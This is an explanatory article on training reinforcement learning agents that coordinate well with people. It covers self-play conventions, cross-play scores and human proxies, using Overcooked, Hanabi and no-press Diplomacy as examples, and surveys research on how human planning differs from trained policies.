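# Human-compatible policies and coordination between people and reinforcement learning agents

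## Partners, policies and the games used to study them

A program trained by reinforcement learning can do a shared task almost perfectly with a copy of itself but badly with a person. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, describe a small example from a cooking game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. After picking up a soup, their trained cook always stepped right, then down, and served it. A second route (down, right, down) takes one more step. When a person blocked the first route by standing in the top right corner, the trained cook kept trying it. People could learn this habit and stay out of the corner, so soups still got served, but only the person adapted. The paper reports this as an informal observation, not a measurement.

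The route is the fastest one available when the partner never stands in that corner, and a copy of the trained cook can easily be such a partner. Why does skill with copies fail to carry over to people, and what training would make it carry over? A *human-compatible* policy is one that does well when the other participants are people who behave as people usually do.

### Rewards, policies and values

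In reinforcement learning an agent (here, a program that chooses actions) acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward later. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

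The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a soup delivered 100 steps from now counts for a little over a third as much as one delivered now. The *value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if an agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its policy.

A multi-agent Markov decision process is the usual formal description of a setting with two or more agents. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward function. In the kitchen, a state records where both cooks stand, what they carry and what is in the pots. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier ones.

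Because the next state depends on everybody's actions, the value of one agent's action depends on the policies of the others. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, make this explicit when they define the value of a move in a board game with several players:

$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\left[V_i(s')\right]$$

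Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except player $i$, drawn from their policies $\pi_{-i}$, and $V_i(s')$ is the value to player $i$ of the resulting state $s'$. The value of an action therefore depends on what the partner does. In the cramped kitchen, stepping right has a high value if the partner keeps out of the corner and a low one if the partner is standing there. The values an agent learns with one partner are therefore specific to that partner.

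If the partner's policy is fixed, the partner is part of the environment, and the problem becomes an ordinary single-agent one. The policy that earns the most reward in that problem is the *best response* to that partner. Anthony and colleagues warn that a best response can do arbitrarily poorly against any policy other than the one it responds to. This causes most of the difficulty in training partners for people, since nobody can write down in advance the policy of the person the agent will be paired with.

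### Shared and opposed interests

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly more general description, the Markov game, in which each player has its own reward function. In a *common-payoff* game, all the reward functions are identical. In a *zero-sum* game, the rewards add up to zero, so with two players, whatever one gains the other loses. *Mixed-motive* games lie in between, because the players gain from working together but also have reasons to let each other down.

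A partner's mistakes have opposite effects in the first two kinds of game. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two toy games, in which the agent makes one choice and then a person makes one. In the zero-sum game, the agent picks the branch where a perfect opponent would limit it to 3 points, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the agent picks the branch where the pair can earn 8, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game. An agent that plans for a perfect opponent can therefore score higher than it expected when it plays a person, while one that plans for a perfect teammate can only score lower if the person makes a mistake.

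### Copies, strangers and imitations

In *self-play*, an agent trains with or against copies of itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define the two-player objective as finding the pair of policies that maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. This objective doesn't account for partners outside the pair. Often several quite different pairs reach the same maximum. Each is then a *convention*, meaning one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, such as driving on the left, that succeeds only if the partners share it.

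*Cross-play* brings the dependence on conventions into view by pairing agents from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the current form of the score. Say that run 1 produces a policy $\pi_1$ for the first seat at the table and a policy $\sigma_1$ for the second, and that run 2 produces $\pi_2$ and $\sigma_2$. The cross-play score is the mean return of the two mixed pairings:

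$$XP = \frac{J(\pi_1, \sigma_2) + J(\pi_2, \sigma_1)}{2}$$

The formula averages over both seatings because the two roles may differ. Suppose two cars score 1 if they pass each other safely and 0 if they collide, and that run 1 settled on the left side of the road while run 2 settled on the right. Each run scores 1 in self-play. Both mixed pairings score 0, so the cross-play score is 0 and the gap between self-play and cross-play is 1, the maximum. A researcher who looked only at the self-play scores would conclude that both runs had produced excellent drivers, but they drive well only with partners that keep to the same side.

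Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, gave the problem of working with strangers the name *ad hoc teamwork*. In their opening example, a cyclist falls and is badly hurt in a foreign park, and several passers-by run to help. The passers-by all want the same thing, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and some of them have no language in common. Stone and colleagues challenged the field to build an agent that could join such a group "without pre-coordination", and they specified a test. The evaluator draws a team of agents that can reach some minimum score together, replaces a random member with the candidate, and records how the team does. The evaluator repeats this over many teams and tasks, and does the same for a rival candidate. The test measures the individual agent, and its teammates are fixed because they may be old programs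 that nobody can change any more or the work of another group.

Stone and colleagues note that if the teammate's strategy is fixed, the newcomer should learn it and play the best response. The analysis gets much harder when the teammate is also adapting, as people do.

*Zero-shot coordination*, introduced by Hu and colleagues, is a related but stricter problem than ad hoc teamwork. Ad hoc teamwork usually gives an agent some time to learn about its teammates while they work. In the zero-shot setting, separately trained agents have no data about each other before they meet, and they play once with the policies they already have. Hu and colleagues imagine independent designers, such as car makers whose vehicles will meet in traffic, who cannot agree on strategies but can agree on a learning rule. This assumption doesn't fit people well, since a person has not agreed to any learning rule. In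 the broader sense relevant to human partners, zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner at the first meeting, without joint practice.

Another approach starts from records of what people do. *Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning of a policy from recorded play. For each recorded situation the model outputs a probability for every available action, and training raises the probability of the action that the person in fact took, by minimising

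$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

over the recordings. Reward plays no part in this. The result predicts people, clumsiness included, and researchers can use it as a practice partner for another agent or, if they train it on separate recordings, as a *human proxy* that stands in for people in tests.

### A formula for imperfect choice

Cloning needs recordings, often a lot of them. The *Boltzmann-rational model* gets by with much less: a set of values and one number, $\beta$, for how reliably a person picks the better action. It gives each action the probability

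$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q(a'))}$$

or, for short, $P(a) \propto \exp(\beta Q(a))$. Take a cook with two routes to the counter, one worth 3 and the other worth 2. At $\beta = 5$ the model has the cook choose the better route 99.3% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the figure is 52.5%, barely better than a coin toss. At $\beta = 0$ it is exactly a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the cook stops making mistakes.

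The choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the values, multiplied by $\beta$. If the values of the two routes differed by 50 points instead of 1, then $\beta = 0.1$ would also give 99.3%, so $\beta$ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards. For any given $\beta$, the model predicts that mistakes that lose little reward are common and mistakes that lose a lot are rare. This is a reasonable first guess about people, but it leaves out mistakes that people make consistently. It also assumes that the modeller knows the person's $Q$, which depends on what the person thinks their partner is going to do.

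Bakhtin and colleagues use the same expression for a different purpose. They write it as $\exp(Q/\kappa)$, with a "temperature" $\kappa$ equal to $1/\beta$, and use it in a planning algorithm as a step in computing what an agent should play.

### Overcooked-AI

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI, the kitchen from the opening example, as a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. The kitchen is a small grid. Each player has six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Onions and dishes never run out. Every delivery gives all players a reward of 20, so this is a common-payoff game, and players can score more only by delivering more soups in the time available.

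The five original layouts make coordination hard in different ways:

- *Cramped Room* is the narrow kitchen. Both cooks work in one tight space and collide easily, so it mostly tests movement.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* puts each player in a better position for some jobs than for others. One may be well placed to fill pots and the other to deliver soup, and the pair does best if each sees this.
- *Coordination Ring* has the players travelling between opposite corners around a loop. If one goes clockwise and the other counterclockwise, they meet head on.
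- *Forced Coordination* removes collisions altogether, but neither player can serve a dish alone, so they need a joint plan.
- *Counter Circuit* has a trick to it: passing onions across the central counter beats carrying them around, if both players think of it.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI, and researchers still use it for work with people, for instance in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own.

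On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player chooses a teammate and points out all of that teammate's cards of one colour or one rank, which uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. A player may play a card without knowing what it is. A wrong play loses the team one of its three lives, and under the published rules a team that loses all three scores zero.

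Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and rank of the 25 cards it needs. Good teams therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives the example of a player who is told that their leftmost card is a 2 when some of the 1s are already on the table. Most players will assume the card is playable, although the hint didn't mention its colour. Another human convention is to discard unidentified cards from oldest to newest. A player who relies on it won't use a hint to protect a teammate's newest card. If the teammate discards newest first, the team loses that card, which may be the only 5 of its colour.

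### No-press Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on a map of 75 provinces. Of these, 34 contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules in detail. Each turn, all players secretly write orders for all their units, then reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold its ground, move, support another unit or (if it is a fleet) convoy an army across water. The game uses no dice. "No-press" means that players may not exchange messages.

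All units are equally strong, so support decides most fights. In an example from Anthony and colleagues, France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy while Germany orders its army in Munich to the same place, and neither army enters. If a French unit in Marseille supports the move, France has two units against one and gets in. But if Italy attacks Marseille from Piedmont on the same turn, the attack cuts the support and neither army enters, so Italy has helped Germany keep France out, though Germany had no way to ask for help.

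*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes Diplomacy as a seven-player zero-sum game, while Anthony and colleagues treat it as mixed-motive. Both are right, because the seven players compete for a fixed prize, but any two of them can gain together at the expense of a third, and hardly anyone wins without such help. Many games end in a draw. Bakhtin and colleagues then score each player by squaring their number of centres and dividing by the sum of all players' squares, so a player with twice as many centres as another gets four times the score.

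When messages are banned, players signal through their orders. Paquette and colleagues explain that players can propose an alliance by ordering support for a neighbour's unit, or declare war by positioning their armies threateningly. Some players propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which looks like a wasted order to anyone who doesn't know the convention.

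## Why self-play settles on conventions people do not share

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and two-player poker without human data. In those games, unlike in cooperative ones, a strategy that is good enough against a perfect opponent is good enough against everybody.

### What a minimax strategy guarantees

Let $u(a,b)$ be the agent's expected reward when it follows strategy $a$ and the other player follows strategy $b$. In a two-player zero-sum game a perfect opponent picks the $b$ that makes $u$ as small as possible. A *minimax strategy* $a^*$ is the one whose worst case is best:

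$$v = \max_a \min_b u(a,b)$$

Since $v$ is the lowest expected reward $a^*$ can receive, $u(a^*,b) \ge v$ for every $b$. In a balanced game $v$ is zero, so an agent playing $a^*$ will not lose in expectation whatever the opponent does, as Bakhtin and colleagues note in their 2022 paper on Diplomacy. An opponent's mistake may raise the agent's expected reward above $v$ or leave it at $v$.

If self-play converges, it reaches an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, point out that in two-player zero-sum games all equilibrium strategies are minimax strategies. Two training runs may therefore find different equilibria without harm, because each strategy is safe against any opponent, including one from the other run.

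In a common-payoff game, an agent that plans for a perfect teammate looks for the best case instead:

$$w = \max_a \max_b u(a,b)$$

The inequality is now reversed. Since $u(a^*,b) \le w$ for every $b$, a partner who departs from the plan can only lower the result or leave it unchanged.

Carroll and colleagues' two toy games are examples of these inequalities. In the competitive game, the agent was guaranteed 3 ($v = 3$), and the person's mistake raised the result to 7. In the cooperative game, the agent went left because that branch could yield 8 ($w = 8$), and the person's mistake lowered the result to 1.

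An agent that allowed for mistakes might have chosen differently. If the person errs with probability $p$, going left is worth $8(1-p) + p = 8 - 7p$ on average. If going right were always worth 5, going left would be better only when $p$ was below 3/7, or about 43%. The agent needs an estimate of how often this person errs, which it can't get from a well-trained copy of itself.

### One game with two perfect solutions

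A partner who never makes mistakes can still be the wrong partner. Take again the two cars that must keep to the same side of the road. If the drivers keep left with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their expected score is

$$J = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when both always keep left or both always keep right. Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium the players reach *equilibrium selection*. The rewards don't determine the answer here, because they are the same in both equilibria.

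Gradient learning settles it by amplifying whatever small difference it starts with. It moves each probability in the direction that raises $J$, and the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 2q - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 2p - 1$$

Each driver becomes more likely to keep left whenever the other keeps left more than half the time. Suppose both start with a 0.51 probability of keeping left, and each step is a tenth of the slope. The first step takes them to 0.512, and every further step multiplies their distance from one half by 1.2, so after 22 steps both always keep left. If they start at 0.49 instead, both end up always keeping right in the same number of steps.

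An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which learning reaches it. In this game the two basins are equally large, and a neural network starts from random weights, so a run is equally likely to begin in either. Even a run that starts exactly on the border will move into one basin, because learning uses sampled games and the first few will happen to favour one side. Every run ends with a perfect score, but two independent runs reach different equilibria half the time.

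Once both drivers always keep left, a longer run or a bigger network only reinforces the habit, because the score is already at its maximum and a driver who switched sides alone would reduce it to 0. Bakhtin and colleagues argue more generally that in games involving cooperation, self-play does not guarantee good results with people even with infinite compute and memory, because there may be arbitrarily many conventions and people use only a few of them. In one of their examples, an agent that learned from scratch to communicate with its copies would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

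Lerer and Peysakhovich saw the same split in real training. Ten agents moved around a grid of roads, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. When an agent was placed in a group that used the other convention, it earned less than it had in its original group. Just 20 recorded actions, two from each driver, were enough to steer training to the side of the road that the group used.

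Most tasks allow more than two conventions. In another of their experiments, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are $20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840$ ways to give each landmark its own symbol. If training picked among them evenly, two runs would choose the same code once in 6,840 tries. Speakers paired with listeners from separate runs scored poorly.

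However, training may favor some conventions over others. In *PopGen* (2026), self-play agents learned to meet at one of four landmarks, in five experiments with four runs each. Only one experiment produced a policy for every landmark, and in another all four runs converged on the western one. If each landmark were equally likely, all four runs would agree in one experiment out of 64 on average. The western landmark may therefore have had a larger basin of attraction, although five experiments are too few to be sure.

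Some conventions have basins of attraction so small that self-play almost never reaches them. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained pairs of agents on a Stag Hunt, in which an agent gets 1 point for reaching a plant, and both get 5 if they step on a stag at the same moment. Early in training the partner is a poor hunter, so going after the stag alone earns nothing and the agents learn to gather plants. Ordinary training did not produce joint hunting in any run. The runs all agreed with each other, but their agents would fail to coordinate with a person who tried to hunt the stag.

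Further training can even make an agent worse with unfamiliar partners. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) trained agents as a team in *Cramped Room*, the narrow Overcooked kitchen, using MAPPO, a common multi-agent algorithm. The agents then earned 18.49 with their training partner and an average of 2.99 with ten other partners. Before the team training, the same agents had earned 9.8 more on average with those ten partners, and their collision rate with them had been 18 percentage points lower.

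In *Coordination Ring*, the Overcooked layout built around a loop, Carroll and colleagues observed that self-play agents usually expected traffic to go in only one direction, clockwise or counterclockwise, for a given part of the job. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

### What "red" came to mean in Hanabi

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the best-known example of a convention that no person would guess. Its agent tracks what each player could be holding and updates these beliefs after every move by working out which hands would have led its partner to make that move. A pair in self-play can therefore easily give moves a private meaning. The game records showed that a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant the other player's newest card was playable, and in over 80%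 of cases the partner played that card next.

This convention is very efficient because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn, and it would normally take more than one hint to show that the card is safe to play. The pair averaged 24.17 points out of 25 and had a perfect score in almost 60% of games. Conventions carried roughly 40% of the information the players had about their cards. But a person who is told that their second card is red learns only that card's color, and has no reason to play their newest card.

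All of the best agents in that work used two colours in this way. Hu and colleagues observe that swapping the names of the colours leaves Hanabi unchanged, so any two of the five colours would work equally well, which gives ten versions of this convention. Their own experiment shows how much such choices affect play between agents. They trained 12 agents with a strong self-play method, varying the random seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second".

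It would be natural to hope that an agent which gets on with other training runs will also get on with people. Hu and colleagues have a discouraging result on this. They took a published self-play bot that averaged 20.99 points with bots differing from it only in their random seed, and had 20 members of a board game club play one game each with it. These players knew Hanabi but were not experts. They averaged 9.15 points, and 17 of the 20 games ended because the team had lost all its lives. (Hu and colleagues count the points on the table at that moment instead of scoring such games as zero.)

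People, like programs, read more into hints than their literal meaning. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, calculated how often each played card should fail if the player knew only what the hints and visible cards strictly imply, and compared this with how often it did fail. On a popular Hanabi website, people's plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal reading predicts. The figure was 21.7 points for the most convention-reliant of five levels of trained agents, although those agents scored higher (24.16 against an average of 18.52 for the human games). Most of the difference for people came from hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch, and such hints look opaque when a machine gives them. The website's players publish their conventions and teach them to newcomers, so the result describes trained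 players and not people in general. Their conventions may be as arbitrary as a program's, but the players learned them from each other, and an agent can't learn them from self-play.

### DORA: superhuman at two, lost among seven

Diplomacy allows an unusually clean comparison because the same method can be tried on two-player and seven-player versions of the game. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned entirely from self-play. On each turn, one network proposes a limited set of candidate orders for every player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. The agent computes an approximate equilibrium among the candidates, plays its part of that equilibrium, and trains both networks toward the result.

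A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions, and a network can't learn to propose a good action it has never tried. DORA therefore takes its current candidates, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units at random, and keeps the variant that does best against the current equilibrium. This procedure adapts a technique called *double oracle*, which gives the agent its name (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration).

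In the two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side, for an average of 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. DORA was still far from a true minimax strategy, since a program trained to beat it won 90.5% of the time. The human players did not find those weaknesses, and because the game is zero-sum, their own errors helped DORA.

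The seven-player tests put one copy of an agent at a table with six copies of another. If the two agents were equally strong, the single copy would score one seventh, or 14.3%. Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet to imitate human games. SearchBot, from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, adds planning to a similar imitation-trained agent and had scored 26.6% in games with people. The "human-start agent" learned by self-play much as DORA did, but it started from networks trained on human games.

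| Other agent | One DORA among six of the other | One of the other among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Human-start agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA, second training run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

If these agents differed only in strength, then whenever agent A did badly among copies of agent B, B should do well among copies of A. SearchBot and DipNet fit this pattern, with SearchBot scoring 49.4% among six DipNets and DipNet scoring 0.8% among six SearchBots. DORA and SearchBot don't fit it, because each scores below 14.3% among copies of the other. The bottom row is even harder to explain by strength, because both agents come from the same method and differ only in their random seed.

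Several incompatible equilibria would produce these numbers. In Diplomacy, a supporting order has to match the supported move exactly. Two neighbours who want to attack a third must agree on which of them attacks and which supports, and either arrangement is stable once everybody plays it. A newcomer used to the other arrangement sends support to a move that never happens. The starting point of training seems to decide which equilibrium a run reaches: the human-start agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, where DORA managed 11.0%. (Later agents from the same group stay closer to human play by penalising departures from it throughout training.)

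Bakhtin and colleagues say only that their results are "consistent with" this explanation. There is no proof that the method reaches an equilibrium outside two-player zero-sum games. An agent may also do badly with unfamiliar players because it has never seen the positions that arise in their games. The opponents in the seven-player tests were models that imitate people, or programs built on those models, rather than actual people. Still, the two DORA runs show that seven-player skill learned in self-play can be specific to one run.

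### Dota 2 and Capture the Flag

Some self-play agents have done well with human teammates. Carroll and colleagues cite the team battle game Dota 2 and a Capture the Flag mode of the shooter Quake, in which mixed teams of people and agents performed well. They argue that the advantage may come from the agents' individual ability rather than from coordination. An agent with excellent aim and reactions can win games for a team whose members hardly work together, so a high win rate alone isn't evidence of coordination.

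Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) treat Dota 2 as equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game, because teammates share all their information and so can act as one player. This explains the success of self-play teams against human opponents, but it doesn't cover mixed teams, since a person and a program don't share one policy. Individual skill is a more plausible explanation for mixed teams, and the results from Hanabi are consistent with it. Players in Hanabi can't see their own cards, so no amount of individual skill makes up for misreading a partner's hints, and the self-play bot did badly with people. The success of self-play in six-player poker is also consistent with this explanation, because the game gives its players little to coordinate despite their number.

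Separate self-play runs don't always end in private conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), agents from five separate runs did about as well with each other as with their own copies, both in completing drives and in how realistic the driving looked. One possible reason is the variety of city streets. Carroll and colleagues guessed in 2019 that agents which must handle many layouts might need more general ways of coordinating than agents trained on a single kitchen. Driving agents may also have fewer arbitrary choices to make than agents on an unmarked grid, if the map already shows which way each lane runs.

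## How people plan differently from a trained policy

Two players who share a convention can still get in each other's way if they judge or notice different things. Two drivers may both keep left, but one pulls out into a gap that the other finds far too small. Cooks who both pass onions across the counter may still clash if one hasn't noticed that the pot is full. Psychologists have measured several such differences in board games and mazes, and there are enough recorded chess games to compare people with trained programs move by move.

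### How far ahead people look

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated how many moves ahead people think in a two-player board game. Players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row. The rules are simple, but the game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ positions in which play can continue.

Their model of a player quickly scores any position using a weighted count of patterns on the board. It scores the position after each possible move and drops the moves that look bad. Then it takes the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, extends it by one move, scores the new positions and passes the results back up the tree. It repeats this, stopping at a random point. The model also makes mistakes, because its scores contain random noise and it may overlook some of the patterns on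 every move.

The researchers could not observe planning depth directly, so they inferred it from people's moves. For each person, they found the model settings (pattern weights, size of the search tree, pruning threshold, noise and rate of oversights) that best reproduced that person's choices. They then measured the length of the main line, the sequence of best moves for both sides, in the fitted model's search tree. The fitted models predicted 40.8% of moves not used in the fitting, well above chance. They also predicted, more loosely, how long people took over each move and which squares they looked at, which is some evidence that people search in roughly this way.

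Thirty people then played five sessions each. Their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. They gained 90 Elo rating points, an advantage that gives the stronger player an expected score of about 63%. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The pattern weights did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth, attention and pattern weights all improved over 100 games, though the weights had started out worse.

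The trend in planning depth is more reliable than the absolute values. The fitted models search four to six moves ahead, which is more than participants reported or earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that noise builds up along each line of play, so the model plans later moves only loosely. The model also often keeps searching after its decision has settled, while people stop more sensibly. A version that stops early gives lower depths.

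First-time players seem to look ahead much less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play tic-tac-toe and a selection from 40 unfamiliar grid games, each game only once. They compared three models of the players. One looks a single move ahead and scores each move by how far it advances the player's own line or blocks the opponent's, another searches about five moves deep, and the last moves at random. On a typical move, the one-step model gave the player's actual choice about 1.7 times the probability that the deep model did and twice the probability that the random model did, so the deep model was only slightly better than guessing. The deep model was more competitive late in the game, when fewer moves remain to consider.

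How far ahead people plan also varies with the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first plans in gem-collecting puzzles with those of planners that looked between one and eight steps ahead. The planner that matched people best was usually the shallowest one that could solve the puzzle. A model that assumes a person always plans to the same depth will therefore often be wrong.

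A trained policy often does not look ahead while it acts, but training has built distant consequences into its learned values. It may therefore leave a corridor now to avoid a traffic jam 30 steps later, a detour that makes no sense to a partner who is thinking three steps ahead.

### What people leave out

Limited look-ahead shortens a plan, but people also simplify the task before they start planning. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a simplified version a *construal*. In their mazes, a construal $c$ is the set of obstacles that a person takes into account. The person computes a plan $\pi_c$ as if no other obstacles existed, then carries it out in the real maze. The value of the construal is

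$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the plan does in the real maze, at a cost of 1 point per step, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles considered. This is a *resource-rational* account, meaning that it judges a way of thinking by what it achieves minus what the thinking costs.

Suppose an obstacle blocks the straight route and going around it takes 12 steps. A person who considers the obstacle loses a total of about 12 points, including 1 for considering it. If they ignore it, they plan to walk straight through and keep bumping into it, and can lose nearly 100 points with the paper's discount factor of 0.99. A person who considers an obstacle in a far corner loses 1 point and saves none, so the best construal leaves it out.

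In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included. People may simply notice whatever is near their path, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles mattered for the choice of route but lay far from it. The obstacles disappeared once people started moving. Participants then saw two obstacles and picked the one they thought had been in the maze. The model predicted what they remembered, including the relevant but distant obstacles.

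Two control groups did no planning. One looked at the same pictures for as long as the original participants had, and the other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path. The construal model still helped explain the planners' memories after Ho and colleagues controlled for what these groups remembered. In another version, people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them, and they mostly inspected the ones the model predicted they would. The researchers also tested ten other explanations, such as distance from the path and ordinary search without simplification. The construal model remained one of the two most important predictors on every measure.

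How people find good construals is still an open question. The researchers computed the best one by trying every subset of obstacles, which means 128 subsets for a maze with seven obstacles, and they say explicitly that this search is not meant to describe the mental process.

A person who plans on a simplified map that omits some obstacles can still find a shortest route. If a shortest route on that map is passable, it is also a shortest route on the full map, because adding obstacles never makes any route shorter. A person and a trained policy may therefore follow the same path for a while with very different information about the room. In Overcooked, the policy typically receives the whole kitchen as input at every step, and considering another object takes no extra computation. The difference in information is likely to matter when a partner changes something that the person had left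 out.

### Lapses, habits and time

The Boltzmann-rational model treats human error as noise, with serious mistakes being rare. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that they also had to model oversights to predict people's moves in a four-in-a-row game. An oversight may do little harm, but a player who overlooks an opponent's three in a row can lose on the next turn.

More time per move doesn't necessarily make people play better. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, their estimated search depth rose with the time limit, but their playing strength did not. According to the fitted models, people overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of searching deeper.

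People's choices also depend on how they reached a situation. A perfect chess player could ignore the earlier moves, because a full description of the current position contains everything relevant to the best move. But in *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found that Maia-3, their network for predicting people's moves, became substantially more accurate when they gave it the previous seven positions. Extending the history to 31 positions brought no significant further gain. The paper suggests that players form plans and reveal them through earlier moves. A policy that sees only the current state cannot persist with a plan in this way, but its human partner may well do so.

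Some habits are specific to individual players. Carlson (2026) reports in *Matilda* that earlier researchers retrained a network on one player's games and improved move prediction by 4 to 5 percentage points, but needed at least 5,000 of that player's games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) starts instead from the profiles of similar "prototype" players, which Carlson says reduces the requirement to about 20 games.

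### Why maximising reward favours speed and narrow margins

Suppose a cook can deliver a soup in 10 steps through a gap that a partner sometimes blocks, or in 12 steps by a route that is always clear. A blocked gap costs 10 extra steps. If the partner blocks it with probability $p$ and the soup is worth 20 points, the gap is the better choice when

$$20\gamma^{10}\left[(1-p) + p\gamma^{10}\right] > 20\gamma^{12}$$

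or, after rearranging, when

$$p < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^{10}}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold is about 21%. Removing the discount hardly changes the threshold if the cooks have a fixed time to deliver as many soups as they can. The gap then saves 2 steps but loses $10p$ steps on average, so it is better whenever $p$ is below 20%.

In self-play, two copies of the agent can learn to time their passes so that $p$, the chance that the partner blocks the gap, is close to zero. Going through the gap is then the better choice even if it saves only one step. With a person who blocks it 30% of the time, the same choice loses time on average, but the agent did not learn this in training.

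Slow reactions make this worse. Two robots that move at 2 metres per second and correct their course 20 times a second each travel 10 centimetres between corrections, so training can shrink the gap between them to little more than that. A person moving at the same speed who takes a quarter of a second to react travels half a metre before correcting course. Unless the reward function penalises near misses, passing within a few centimetres earns the same reward as passing a metre apart.

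*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a drone that learned largely in simulation to fly near its physical limits and won several races against human champions. Flying this way is useful in racing, which rewards speed for its own sake. A similar reward on a shared road would push an agent toward the same style unless its training partners or reward function discouraged narrow margins.

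People often stop looking once they have found something good enough, which Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. A satisficer accepts the first action whose value reaches a threshold, whereas an optimiser picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$. For example, a cook who is content with any route of 12 steps or fewer may never discover a 10-step route.

However, a person who passes up a faster route may also care about something the reward function leaves out, such as comfort or effort. Collins and colleagues saw a hint of this when their players offered each other draws. Players turned down 59 of 142 offers, and an exploratory analysis suggests they weighed their expected winnings against the downsides of playing on, and were somewhat more willing to continue if the game was fun. A partner needs to know which explanation applies, because the cook who settled for the first acceptable route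 may be glad to learn a faster one, while the cook who dislikes squeezing past people will refuse it.

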